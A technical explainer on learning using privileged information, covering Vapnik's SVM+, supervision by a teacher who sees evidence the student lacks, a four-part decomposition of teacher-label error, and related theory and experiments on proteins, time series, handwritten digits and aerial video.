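# Learning using privileged information, and supervision by a teacher who sees evidence the student never receives

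## The two settings and the four parts of a teacher's label

Learning using privileged information is a form of machine learning in which the training data include facts about each example that will be missing when the trained program is used. Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of the support vector machine, introduced the idea in 2006. He started from the observation that a human student seems to need far fewer examples than any learning machine. One plausible reason is that a teacher gives explanations and comparisons along with the answers.

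In a related setting, only the teacher sees the extra facts, and the learner gets the ordinary input plus the teacher's answer. Much practical supervision has this form, whether or not anyone chose it. For example, a radiologist reports on a film with the patient's history at hand, and a judge rules after a hearing that the case file only partly records. A little probability theory is enough to work out how much of the teacher's evidence reaches the learner and which of the teacher's mistakes come with it.

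### A doctor, a film and a biopsy

Suppose a hospital wants a program that reads chest X-rays for lung cancer, and a doctor prepares the training data. For each patient, she looks at the X-ray, reads the biopsy report, and writes down how likely she thinks cancer is. The program will later get only the X-rays.

The doctor is the teacher and the program is the student. The film is the student input, x, which the student has both in training and in use. The biopsy report is privileged information, z, available only while the data are being prepared. Whether the patient has cancer is the truth, y. The doctor's answer is the teacher label, g. Needles can miss tumours, pathologists can misread slides, and the doctor has habits of her own, so g can differ from y even when she has the biopsy report.

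Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, define the original setting by its training data, a list of triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is their symbol for z. The learner must return a rule that uses x alone, and the measure of success is the rule's error rate, as in ordinary classification. One of their examples is predicting the outcome of surgery from what doctors know beforehand, with the complications of past operations as x*. In another, x is the image of a biopsy and x* is the pathologist's written impression of it. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, write that privileged information changes how the algorithm learns a predictor but not what the predictor may use after deployment. In their medical example, laboratory biopsies help to train an image classifier that will screen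 patients with non-invasive tools only.

In the reversed setting the training list shrinks to pairs (x, g). That changes three things.

One difference between the two settings is whether the learning algorithm receives the privileged evidence z. Vapnik's algorithm receives x* for every training example, and SVM+, his support vector machine with a teacher's explanations, uses it to estimate how hard each example is. In the reversed setting, only the doctor sees the biopsy report, and the algorithm gets information from it only through the doctor's label.

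The two settings also differ in whether the data include true labels. In Vapnik and Izmailov's formulation, Nature generates y, and the teacher generates only x*. The correct answers are in the data however poor the explanations are, so a learner with enough of them can find its best rule without any help. The privileged information z helps it find that rule faster. Pairs (x, g) contain no correct answers, so the doctor's evidence and her habits both affect which rule the student learns, however much data it gets.

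A mistaken teacher therefore does different harm in the two settings. In Vapnik's setting, the teacher gives useless explanations, while in the reversed setting the teacher writes wrong answers and the student trains on them.

Some methods mix the two settings. *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) connects Vapnik's idea with distillation, which means training a student to match a teacher's outputs. The teacher model learns from x* and y, then produces soft labels, which are probabilities instead of definite classes. The student minimizes a weighted sum of two losses, with weight 1 − λ on fitting the true labels and λ on fitting the soft ones. At λ = 1 the student no longer uses the true labels and is in the reversed setting, although its teacher did learn from them.

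Vapnik and Izmailov say in a footnote that a rule built on x* cannot beat the best possible rule built on x, "since all information originates in space X". This is true of the pathologist, who only describes the image, but not of their own surgery example, because complications happen after the doctors have recorded x, and no study of x would reveal them all. Evidence like these complications makes the reversed setting difficult because the teacher can know things that no student could work out.

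### What the student learns is an average

Suppose the student trains under squared loss, so that predicting f(x) when the label is g costs (g − f(x))². Take all the films that look alike to the program, which is to say all the cases with the same x. The doctor's labels vary among them because the biopsies vary. The student has to give one number to the whole group, and the number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of labels is their mean. With unlimited data, then, a student flexible enough to fit any function of x settles on

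f(x) = E(g | x),

the average of the teacher's label given the student's input.

Suppose no program could tell apart a hundred films, thirty from patients with cancer and seventy from patients without. The doctor reads the biopsies and correctly labels the thirty 1 and the rest 0. The student learns only that three in ten such patients have cancer, so it answers 0.3 for all hundred, which is the best answer anyone could give from the film.

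The same average appears in work on the original setting. Vapnik and Izmailov transfer a teacher's features into the student's input space by defining each transferred feature as a conditional expectation given x. Bokov and colleagues describe deploying a predictor that learned with x* by averaging its output over the values of x* that are likely given x. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of how language models learn from better-informed copies of themselves, imitation also averages out information that only the teacher holds. This produces an imitation gap, a difference between the informed teacher's behaviour and what the less informed student learns by copying it. The review notes that copying works well where the student can recover from its own input what the teacher knew.

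### Signal, lost signal, inherited error, filtered error

Write ȳ(x) for the average of the truth given x, and ḡ(x) for the average of the teacher's label given x. Assume for now that x and z together settle y. Any teacher label then splits exactly into four parts,

g = S + L + I + F.

| Part | Formula | In the X-ray case | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal that x predicts (S) | ȳ(x) | The rate of cancer among films that look like this one | The student learns it |
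| Lost signal (L) | y − ȳ(x) | What the biopsy reveals about this patient beyond the film | The student cannot use it |
| Inherited error (I) | ḡ(x) − ȳ(x) | The doctor's habit of overruling negative biopsies when the film shows a certain scar | The student copies it |
| Filtered error (F) | (g − y) − I | Slips that nothing on the film predicts | It averages out |

Lost signal and filtered error both average to zero at every x. The student's answer is therefore S + I. (If chance affects y beyond what x and z determine, replace y in the formulas for L and F with its average given x and z. The leftover chance adds the same amount to the teacher's risk and the student's.)

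The student inherits the part of the doctor's error that can be predicted from x, and the rest is filtered out. This is true however the mistake arose, and whether the doctor would call it a bias or a slip. For example, her distrust of negative biopsies is a mistake about z, but the student copies its average effect because the scar that triggers it is visible on the film.

Real X-ray labels contain this mixture, and its parts are hard to separate. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for the same 500 chest X-ray studies. For one set, five radiologists labelled the images without access to reports or records, and their majority vote became the label. For the other, a different radiologist labelled the summary section of each written report, whose author could draw on clinical history and earlier films. Agreement was low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0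 at chance and 1 at full agreement, averaged between 0.312 and 0.430, depending on how uncertain labels were treated. In 65 studies, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) was labelled as present from the report but not from the images. The same was true of edema (fluid within the lung) in 49 studies. The reports often described an effusion as "decreased" or "trace residual", wording that makes sense only in comparison with an earlier film.

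For an image model that trains on such report labels, some of those positives may be lost signal, since fluid can be present but too faint to show on the film. Others may be errors, where the report's author kept carrying forward an old diagnosis for too long. The counts cannot separate the two, because nobody had an independent y.

A disagreement in the opposite direction is easier to classify. In 223 studies, the image readers marked an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the central chest) but the report label was negative. Jain and colleagues suspect this happened because the labelling rules told the report reader to mark only the most specific condition and leave the broader category blank. If so, the disagreement is inherited error caused by the rules. The enlarged heart that led the reader to leave the broader category blank is visible on the film, so a model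 trained on these labels would learn to leave it blank too.

### When better evidence gets through

Since the student ends up at ḡ(x), giving the doctor better evidence helps the student only if it brings ḡ(x) closer to ȳ(x).

Suppose that one in ten patients whose films show a certain scar has cancer. A doctor without biopsy results finds the scar alarming and labels every such film with a 0.5 probability of cancer. With biopsy results, she labels each patient correctly, so her labels on these films average 0.1. A student trained on her new labels answers 0.1 instead of 0.5, although it never sees a biopsy result. In this case, the biopsies give the student signal by correcting the average label.

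A doctor who already knew the scar's true rate would write 0.1 on every such film. With biopsies, she would write 1 for the ten in a hundred patients who are ill and 0 for the others. Her mean squared error would drop from 0.09 to zero, but the student's prediction would stay at 0.1. The hospital would have paid for a hundred biopsies that made the teacher's labels much more accurate without improving the student.

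Bokov and colleagues make a similar distinction within Vapnik's setting. They call the difference in risk between a predictor that never has x* and one that always has it the potential of privileged information. How much of this potential is realized depends on how one turns the informed predictor into a rule on x alone, and a careless choice can lose all of it. The scar examples show the same thing for labels, except that in the reversed setting squared loss determines the conversion, so nobody gets to choose it.

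### When the student beats its teacher

A student who sees only the film can be more accurate than a doctor who sees both the film and the biopsy, if the doctor is erratic enough. The condition below is derived here from standard facts about variance.

Let risk mean the average squared distance from the truth. The teacher's error is g − y = I + F. At any fixed x the inherited error is a constant and the filtered error averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes:

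teacher risk = E(I²) + E(F²).

The student answers S + I where the truth is S + L. Its error is I − L, and by the same argument

student risk = E(I²) + E(L²).

Inherited error increases the teacher's and the student's error equally. The student is more accurate than the teacher exactly when the filtered error is larger, in mean square, than the lost signal.

To put this in terms of labels and truth, note that among cases with the same x, the label varies as L + F and the truth varies as L. Averaged over x, the variance of the label is E(L²) + 2E(LF) + E(F²), and its covariance with the truth is E(L²) + E(LF). Subtracting twice the covariance from the variance leaves E(F²) − E(L²). So the student beats its teacher when

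the average of Var(g | x) > 2 × the average of Cov(g, y | x).

The left side measures how much the doctor's labels vary among films that look alike. The covariance measures how much that variation follows the patients' actual condition. Suppose we fit a straight line that predicts truth from label, comparing only patients whose films look alike. The student wins if the slope is below one half, meaning that a label one point higher goes with a truth less than half a point higher.

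This connects with research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that the student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit, the mean squared distance between the student's predictions and the labels it trained on. The proof assumes that the student picks the best fit from a convex set of functions (a set that contains every mixture of its members) and that the truth lies in that set. For a fully flexible student, the misfit is the average of Var(g | x). If x determines the truth, the covariance is zero and the gain equals the misfit. If part of the truth lies in z, no function of x can represent it, so the second assumption fails. The gain then falls short of the misfit by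 twice the covariance and may be negative. The paper also proves a version for a student that can only get within a distance ε of the truth, with a guarantee weaker by a term of order √ε. In the reversed setting, the lost signal takes the place of ε and need not be small.

Li and Cai (2026) provide a closer match in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, where they study students that project the labels onto a fixed space of functions. The student's gain over its supervisor is then the error that the projection removes, minus the part of the truth that the space cannot represent. The two formulas agree because averaging given x is itself a projection. Li and Cai also give a reason not to rank teachers by accuracy. In a two-dimensional example, they build two worlds whose supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's risk is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending on whether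 the large errors point in a direction the student can represent.

Anyone with enough pairs (x, g) can estimate Var(g | x), but estimating the covariance requires y, which is not available in the reversed setting. Li and Cai show that this matters by constructing two worlds with identical inputs and identical supervisor labels. The same student's risk is 3 below its supervisor's in one world and 1 above it in the other. No amount of teacher-labelled data would distinguish the two worlds, though a few true labels could.

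### A worked example

Let x, z and u be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. The truth is

y = 2x + z,

and the teacher writes

g = (2 + c)x + az + bu.

The variable u is an irrelevant cue that only the teacher sees, such as whether the patient comes from a clinic the doctor distrusts. The number c is the extra weight she puts on what the film shows. The right values are 1 for a, her weight on the privileged evidence, and 0 for b.

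The four parts can be read off. The signal is 2x, the lost signal is z, the inherited error is cx, and the filtered error is (a − 1)z + bu. Note that the filtered error includes her misuse of z as well as her reaction to u, because x predicts neither. Both z and u average to zero at each x, so the student learns (2 + c)x, and the risks are

teacher risk = c² + (a − 1)² + b²,
student risk = c² + 1.

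The 1 is the price of not having z. Compare a careful doctor with an erratic one, both with c = 0.5:

| | Careful teacher | Erratic teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on z (a) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Weight on the irrelevant cue (b) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance of g given x (a² + b²) | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| Twice the covariance with y given x (2a) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Teacher risk | 0.5 | 3.14 |
| Student risk | 1.25 | 1.25 |

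Both students are the same function, 2.5x, but the careful doctor has a lower risk than her student and the erratic doctor has a higher risk than hers. The erratic doctor's student looks impressive only because its teacher is bad. Every risk in the table includes c² = 0.25, the error from overweighting the film. Both students have learned this overweighting in full, and more labels from either doctor would not remove it.

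A student trained on the true labels would reach a risk of 1, so copying the teacher's error adds 0.25 to the risk. Mixing in some true labels, as Lopez-Paz and colleagues do, would shrink this added risk quickly. Under squared loss with weight λ on the teacher, the student's excess weight on x falls from c to λc, and the added risk falls from c² to λ²c². At λ = 0.5, the added risk is 0.0625.

The misfit would be a poor guide here. It is 1.25 for the careful doctor, and her student is worse than she is by 0.75.

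A teacher can also do worse than the student by overreacting to the biopsy, even if she does not react to the irrelevant cues u (b = 0). If a exceeds 2, then (a − 1)² exceeds 1 and the student does better, because ignoring good evidence does less harm than giving it more than twice its proper weight. If b = 0 and a is between 0 and 2, the teacher always does better.

### A proxy in the student's input

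All this took for granted that the student's input holds no trace of u. Suppose it does. The films carry a small stamp from the referring clinic, and the stamp, p, equals +1 or −1 with correlation r to the cue u, while being unrelated to the disease or to anything else in the example. The average of u given p is then rp, and the student learns

2.5x + brp.

The new term is unrelated to y and adds r²b² to the student's risk. That part of the doctor's reaction to u is now inherited error instead of filtered error, and only the remaining (1 − r²)b² still averages out.

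For the erratic doctor, b² is 2.25, so a stamp with r = 0.5 raises the student's risk from 1.25 to about 1.81. The student's risk equals hers near r = 0.92 and exceeds it at r = 0.95, where it is about 3.28. Her labels are the same in every case. A student that learned from true labels would give the stamp a weight of zero, so the harm comes from combining a richer input with a fallible teacher.

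Richer input can also help, if it is a proxy for z. Let q be a mark on the film with correlation s to the biopsy result. The student now learns 2.5x + asq, and its risk is

c² + (1 − s²) + s²(1 − a)².

The student loses less signal, but the doctor's misuse of z becomes partly predictable and the student starts to copy it. With s = 0.8, the careful doctor's student improves from 1.25 to 0.61, and the erratic doctor's student improves to 1.02. Nobody could tell a mark like q from a stamp like p from x and g alone, because each helps to predict what the doctor will write.

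### What the result assumes

The student needs many labels to average out their variance. With only ten labels at each value of x, a tenth of the variance remains in the student's answer, which is 0.23 for the erratic doctor and 0.125 for the careful one. The careful doctor's labels are therefore more useful when labels are scarce, even though the two doctors' students converge with enough data. Real films never repeat exactly, so a student has to pool similar cases, which makes it hard to say in advance how many labels are enough.

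It also needs a student that does not memorize individual labels. Neural networks can memorize them, and tend to when trained for a long time on noisy labels, usually after first learning the regularities. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracked this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They replaced a chosen share of the labels with randomly drawn wrong digits and trained a network of about 670,000 parameters for 200 passes through the data. Then they measured how much its predictions depended on the particular wrong labels. The dependence grew on the training images and stayed near zero on test images with freshly drawn wrong labels, as expected if the network had memorized errors that do not help predict new cases.

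Their most extreme condition shows inherited error in isolation. With every training label replaced by a random wrong digit, accuracy on the test images fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, though the predictions still held information about the true digit. The average label for a picture of a 7 covers the nine other digits and leaves out the 7, so a network that learns this average avoids the right answer. The experiments cover one architecture, small datasets and artificial noise, and a doctor's mistakes are seldom as unrelated to the film as random labels are.

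The last assumption is that the loss targets the average label. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, restate a known lemma that for every Bregman divergence, the best single prediction is the mean of the labels. Bregman divergences include squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence behind ordinary cross-entropy training. Swapping the two arguments of the divergence changes the target. For Kullback–Leibler, it becomes a normalized geometric mean, which favours confident labels. If the doctor writes 0.99 on one film and 0.5 on its look-alike, the target is 0.745 in ordinary training and about 0.91 with the arguments swapped.

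Scoring by yes-or-no answers changes the results again. Suppose certain films always mean cancer, but the doctor, through random slips, writes "cancer" on only 70% of them. Her slips on these films are all missed cancers, so they don't average to zero, and a student trained with squared loss predicts 0.7 instead of 1, an error of 0.3. If the student's answer is rounded at one half, it is right every time. But on the hundred look-alike films with thirty cancers among them, the same rounding misses all thirty.

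## Vapnik's support vector machine with a teacher's explanations

Vapnik proposed learning using privileged information in 2006, in the afterword to the second edition of his book *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*, where he called it hidden information and sketched SVM+. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A New Learning Paradigm*, gave the idea its present name and tested it on proteins, a time series and handwritten digits. SVM+ uses the teacher's explanations only to estimate how much error to tolerate on each training example.

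### Margin and slack

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts examples into two classes by drawing a flat boundary between them. With the labels y coded as +1 and −1, it computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and answers with the sign of the result. If one boundary separates the training examples perfectly, many others usually do too. The SVM picks the boundary with the widest empty strip on either side, called the margin. To find it, the SVM minimizes ‖w‖² subject to

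yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The strip extends 1/‖w‖ to each side, so smaller weights mean a wider margin. For curved boundaries, the SVM replaces the products of inputs with a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two examples are, and keeps the rest of the method the same.

Real classes usually overlap, and then no boundary satisfies every constraint. The SVM therefore allows each example some slack ξᵢ and minimizes

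½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

An example with no slack lies on the correct side of the boundary, outside the margin. An example with slack between 0 and 1 lies inside the margin but still on the correct side, and one with slack above 1 is misclassified. The constant C is the penalty for each unit of slack.

Learning is much slower when the classes overlap, at least in the worst case. With separable classes, the standard bound on the error shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, but with overlapping classes the excess over the best achievable error shrinks only like 1/√n. By Vapnik and Izmailov's figures, a bound of the same size takes 320 examples when the classes are separable and 100,000 when they overlap. They guess that this is because an SVM with overlapping classes has to estimate a slack for each of the n examples as well as its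 weights, so it always has more unknowns than examples.

They support the guess with an imaginary "Oracle SVM", in which a teacher tells the learner how much slack each training example has under the best possible rule. The learner puts these numbers into the constraints and estimates only w and b. Its error then approaches that of the best rule at the rate 1/n, even though the classes still overlap.

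### Slack as a function of the teacher's evidence

No real teacher knows the slacks, so SVM+ estimates them from the privileged information. It assumes that slack is a simple function of z, such as v·z + k, and learns this function together with the rule. In the notation used here, the problem is to minimize

½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖v‖² + C Σ (v·zᵢ + k)

subject to

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (v·zᵢ + k) and v·zᵢ + k ≥ 0.

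The learner now estimates v and k instead of n separate slacks, and it discards v and k after training. The final rule is still the sign of w·x + b, so it doesn't need z.

A small example shows what the notes do. In Vapnik and Izmailov's biopsy example, some of the pathologist's notes are confident and others report "small clusters of abnormal cells of unclear origin". Take two images with a "clear" note and two with an "unclear" note, and let γ be negligible. Images with the same note must share the same slack, which has to be large enough for the worse of the two. Now compare two rules with equally wide margins:

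| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin violations on the clear images | 0 and 0 | 1.1 and 0 |
| Margin violations on the unclear images | 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.2 and 0 |
| Total slack in an ordinary SVM | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Total slack in SVM+ | 2.4 | 4.6 |

Each rule misclassifies two images. An ordinary SVM rates B slightly higher, while SVM+ rates A much higher because both of A's mistakes are on images the pathologist found unclear. Vapnik and Izmailov call this similarity control, since the notes determine which training examples the learner treats as alike.

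The constant γ controls how far slack may vary with z. If γ is very large, v shrinks to zero and all examples share one slack. Gavrilov (2012) points out in *SVM+*, a set of reading-group slides, that SVM+ can also discard the privileged information and return the ordinary SVM's solution. This happens when γ is near zero and the function of z is flexible enough to give every example its own slack. This flexibility requires the user to tune four settings instead of two.

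### What the notes can and cannot do

In *SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014) show that for any SVM+ solution, they can construct weights that make a weighted SVM return the same rule. A weighted SVM is an older method that replaces the single slack penalty C with a separate penalty cᵢ for each training example. Everything the learner gained from the teacher's evidence, such as a protein's structure or a pathologist's report, can therefore be expressed as just one number per training example.

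The reverse does not hold. Lapin and his co-authors construct a weighted-SVM solution that SVM+ cannot reach with any privileged features or any settings. They also observe that the weights equivalent to SVM+ emphasize outliers. This sounds odd for a method that is supposed to excuse hard examples, but it follows from the equations. At the optimum, the equivalent weights satisfy

Σ (cᵢ − C) = 0 and Σ (cᵢ − C)(v·zᵢ + k) = γ‖v‖² ≥ 0.

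The weights thus average C, and they tend to be higher where slack is higher.

Suppose one training image has the wrong label and the learned rule keeps every other image outside the margin. Any other image with positive slack then has more slack than it needs, so its weight is zero and its term in the second sum is negative. For that sum to be at least zero, the mislabelled image must have a weight of at least C, the weight it would have in an ordinary SVM. So no note, however explicit, can stop a lone bad label from affecting the rule SVM+ learns. A weighted SVM can exclude the mislabelled example by setting its weight to zero.

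SVM+ penalizes slack at the full rate C, whatever the teacher's notes contain. It uses the notes only to force examples with similar notes to have similar slacks, which leaves the learner with fewer ways to fit the data.

*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) instead describes SVM+ as a method that concentrates on easy examples and plays down hard ones. That is a fair description of the Oracle SVM, where slack carries no penalty, but the calculation above supports Lapin and his co-authors' reading of SVM+ itself. Sharmanska and her co-authors also propose Margin Transfer, which does play down hard examples. It first trains an SVM on z alone and records how far each example falls on the correct side of the boundary. It then trains an SVM on x that requires only this distance for each example, or 0.1 if the distance is smaller, instead of the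 usual 1. An example that was hard to classify from z therefore has little influence on the final rule. The method assumes that an example that can't be classified from z can't be classified from x, which can be false when z leaves out something that x shows.

### Proteins, a time series and poems about digits

The task in the protein experiment was to distinguish two superfamilies of proteins by their amino-acid sequences. Biologists define these superfamilies largely by three-dimensional structure, which is slow and difficult to measure. Structure therefore served as z, and it nearly determined the label. The SVM used a profile kernel to compare sequences and a similarity score called MAMMOTH to compare structures.

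Vapnik, in *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*, a set of lecture slides, counts 77 comparisons between SVM and SVM+. SVM+ had a lower error rate in 66 of them and made no improvement in the other 11. In 39 cases it cut the error by a factor of at least 1.6, and in nine of those by a factor of five or more. He also lists error rates for 30 pairs of superfamilies, including these:

| Pair of superfamilies | SVM on sequences | SVM+ | SVM on structures |
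|---|---|---|---|
| b.30.5 and b.80.1 | 43.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| c.36.1 and c.68.1 | 8.9% | 0% | 0% |
| c.55.1 and c.55.3 | 45.1% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| b.18.1 and c.55.3 | 38.1% | 36.6% | 0% |
| b.18.1 and c.55.1 | 36.2% | 36.2% | 0% |
| Average of all 30 pairs | 20.1% | 12.4% | 1.3% |

On average, SVM+ closed about 41% of the gap between learning from sequences and classifying from structures, but the variation across pairs matters more than the average. In the last two pairs, the structures fully determined the class, yet the sequence classifier gained almost nothing from them. Evidently, privileged information must be accurate and also vary with the errors that the learner makes on x.

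Vapnik generated the time series with the Mackey–Glass equation, a standard test case in which the rate of change depends on the current value and an earlier one. The student input was the latest four values, x(t) to x(t − 3), and the label recorded whether the series would be higher at t + Δ than at t. The privileged information z was the two values just before t + Δ and the two just after it, which turned the task from extrapolation into something close to interpolation. Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (2010), report a clear advantage for privileged information here, as in the protein and digit experiments.

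In the best known of the three experiments, the learner had to tell handwritten 5s from 8s in images that the experimenters had reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. Natalia Pavlovich, a professor of Russian poetry, wrote a short poem about each of 100 training digits. According to Nautilus' *Teaching Me Softly* (2013), one poem about a 5 compares it to a snake: "It is going to jump and bite." Pavlovich then scored each digit on 21 attributes drawn from the poems, such as stability from 0 to 3 and aggressiveness from 0 to 2. These scores were the privileged information, z. A second set of descriptions, in terms of yin and yang, worked about equally well.

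Nautilus adds that a task that might have needed 100,000 examples might need only 300 with this method. These numbers match the theoretical comparison between 1/√n and 1/n, and the experiment had only 100 poems, so they should not be read as a measured result. Nautilus also reports that Vapnik was unsure whether the teacher has to be right, although consistency seemed to matter. SVM+ makes this plausible, because the data already contains the correct labels, and a score for how aggressive a digit is helps if digits with similar scores are similarly hard for the pixel classifier, even if no digit is really aggressive.

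On the same digit task, Lapin, Hein and Schiele learned the weights without the poems or any other privileged features, by choosing those that gave the lowest error on a separate validation set. With a large validation set, their weighted SVM beat both the ordinary SVM and SVM+. But this method needs a great many labelled examples, which the poems were meant to make unnecessary. The result shows that SVM+ can be improved on, but it is less informative about what to do when labels are scarce.

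### Conditions for the fast rate

The Oracle SVM reaches the rate 1/n because it is given the slacks. SVM+ has to learn its slack function from data, which can bring back the slow rate. Vapnik and Izmailov bound the error of a close relative of SVM+ by a sum of two terms. The first shrinks like (h + h*)/n, where h is the VC dimension of the rules on x and h* is that of the slack functions on z. VC dimension is the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. The second term is the probability that the learned slack function predicts an error. In standard situations, this probability approaches its best value only at the rate √(h*/n). Vapnik and Izmailov say that a good teacher can choose z to make it converge faster, but they describe this too as a guess.

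Pechyony and Vapnik worked out when the guess is true. They study privileged empirical risk minimization (Privileged ERM), a simplified SVM+ without the margin terms. It picks a rule h on x and a correcting function φ on z so as to minimize the total loss of φ, on condition that h has no more loss than φ on any training example. In the version they analyse, the learner may break this condition at a cost. They prove that the error of h approaches that of the best rule at the rate 1/n under three main conditions:

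- Some correcting function has exactly the same loss as the best rule on x, on every example that can occur.
- Pairs of h and φ that break the condition do so by at least a fixed amount on average, unless φ itself has a high loss.
- In the combined problem, a pair that is nearly as good as the best one also makes nearly the same errors.

The equal-loss condition is the hardest to meet because it must be possible to predict from z where the best rule on x will fail, which is different from predicting the right answer. In the four-part split, this means using z to identify the training labels that differ from what x predicts because of lost signal. If no correcting function does this, the fast guarantee still holds, but for a worse target than the best rule.

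Pechyony and Vapnik illustrate the gain with an input that takes only four values. The best available rule has an error rate of 1/4 − 2ε, and a very different rule has 1/4 + ε. An ordinary learner needs on the order of 1/ε² examples to tell them apart. The teacher chooses z so that no correcting function matches the second rule's pattern of errors. Any correcting function that allows for those errors then has an error rate of at least 1/2, so the learner soon discards the second rule.

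In this example, the fast guarantee begins at 12 training examples for the learner with a teacher. For the ordinary learner, it begins after 1/(18ε²) examples, or about 556 when ε is 0.01. Both learners have the fast rate after that, so the teacher's advantage is limited to sample sizes between these two thresholds. The example also contains a correcting function with no errors, but it is useless to the learner because no rule on x can match it on every example.

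Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found a mistake in this theory. Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that the capacity of the combined problem is the sum of the capacities on x and z. Sharoni and Sabato give a counterexample in which each capacity is d and the combined capacity is 3d. For right-or-wrong losses, they prove that the combined capacity is at most about 13.77(d + d* + 1), where d is the capacity of the rules on x and d* is the capacity of the functions on z. This bound still grows in proportion to d + d*, so in this case the mistake affects the constants in the theory's error bound but not its rate in n.

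Their further result is more damaging. They treat φ as a flag for training examples that the learner should ignore, for instance because a crowd worker's label looks unreliable. Ignoring an example adds as much to the training objective as misclassifying it, much as SVM+ penalizes slack in full. The privileged learner's training objective can therefore never be lower than the ordinary learner's training error. Any improvement in the guarantee has to come from the terms for limited data, which grow with d*. Sharoni and Sabato show that the privileged guarantee can beat the ordinary one only if d* is at most about 2.25d. Even if φ flags exactly the examples that no rule on x can get right, their condition for an improvement requires d* to be no larger than d.

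This excludes many attractive uses. For example, if x is a low-resolution scan and z is a high-resolution scan of the same patient, functions of z will normally have much more capacity than functions of x. But the result compares worst-case guarantees, and a learner can do better than its guarantee. It also assumes a right-or-wrong loss, while SVM+ minimizes slack, which is easier to compute with. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that privileged information might still help by making such a substitute loss follow the true one more closely.

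Pechyony and Vapnik left open how to handle a learner who does not fully trust the teacher. They suggested letting the loss of h exceed that of φ by up to a fixed tolerance on each example. This would limit the damage from a note that wrongly marks a hard example as easy.

### Transferring features from z to x

A method that reduces a pathologist's report to one weight per image discards most of what the report says. Vapnik and Izmailov's second mechanism, knowledge transfer, tries to keep more of it. Its steps are:

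1. Train a classifier on the privileged information alone.
2. Break this classifier into a small number of features of z, such as its similarity to a few typical reports.
3. For each feature, learn a function of x that predicts it.
4. Train the final classifier on these predicted features, with or without the original x.

In use, the program computes the predicted features from x, so the final rule again needs no z.

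A fragment of the teacher's knowledge may be easier to learn than the whole. For example, predicting from pixels whether a pathologist would report abnormal clusters may take a simpler function, and so fewer examples, than predicting cancer directly. Vapnik and Izmailov note that this fails if the classifier on z is a single weighted sum. There is then only one feature to transfer, and predicting it from x is about as hard as the original problem. With a quadratic kernel, the classifier splits into at most as many features as z has dimensions.

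Vapnik and Izmailov tested the method on aerial video. The classifier had to decide whether a picture of terrain from a wide-view, low-resolution camera contained a target. Pictures from a narrow-view, high-resolution camera were available only during training. Image processing produced 15 features for the wide view and 116 for the narrow one. The transfer classifier used the 15 wide-view features and predictions of all 116 narrow-view features. They trained each classifier on 50 random subsets at each of five sizes, from 64 to 192 examples.

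The benefit of transfer grew with the amount of data. At 192 examples, transfer closed almost 70% of the gap between the classifier with only the wide view and the one with the narrow view. Even at its best, the transfer classifier had twice the error rate of the narrow-view classifier. If both figures refer to 192 examples, transfer cut the wide-view classifier's error by slightly more than half.

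Some of the remaining gap may come from detail that the wide-view camera never recorded. The rest could come from having only 192 examples, and Vapnik and Izmailov expect better features and better regression to reduce it. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

This test also falls in the setting where Sharoni and Sabato find no guarantee for Privileged ERM, because z has many more features than x. Their theorem does not cover knowledge transfer, which uses z to build new inputs rather than to flag examples. The predicted features are still functions of x, so they can only reduce the amount of training data needed.

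The true labels also limit the harm from a teacher's mistakes. Suppose the pathologist tends to report abnormal clusters wherever the slide has a staining fault. The program learns to predict these false reports from the image, but the final classifier trains on the true labels, so it will give little weight to a feature that does not help predict them.

### A measure of what privileged information is worth

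A hospital cannot use any of these results to determine in advance whether a particular kind of z is worth collecting. Bokov and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on SVM+ or any other learning algorithm. It comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the risk of a rule drawn at random from a distribution over rules. The bound grows with the average training error and with the distribution's distance from a prior distribution that the learner fixes before seeing the data.

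For rules on x alone, let Z be the average of exp(−λr) over the prior, where r is a rule's training error and λ sets how heavily errors count. Z is large when many of the rules that the prior favours fit the data well. Let Z* be the same quantity for rules that see both x and z. The proposed measure is the gap

ΔZ = log Z* − log Z.

Bokov and colleagues prove that ΔZ is positive exactly when the informed predictor has the tighter bound, meaning that the drop in training error outweighs the penalty for any extra complexity. This result covers only the potential of z. They give a stricter test for the rule that remains after removing z. That rule has a tighter bound than the ordinary learner if ΔZ exceeds λ times the amount by which the removal increases training error. Both results compare bounds, and a tighter bound does not guarantee a lower true risk.

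One of their experiments estimates the shape of two overlapping clusters from only eight points, where z is the cluster each point came from. They varied the overlap and averaged over 14 datasets at each setting. The gap correlated strongly (r = 0.911) with how much better the model predicted new points.

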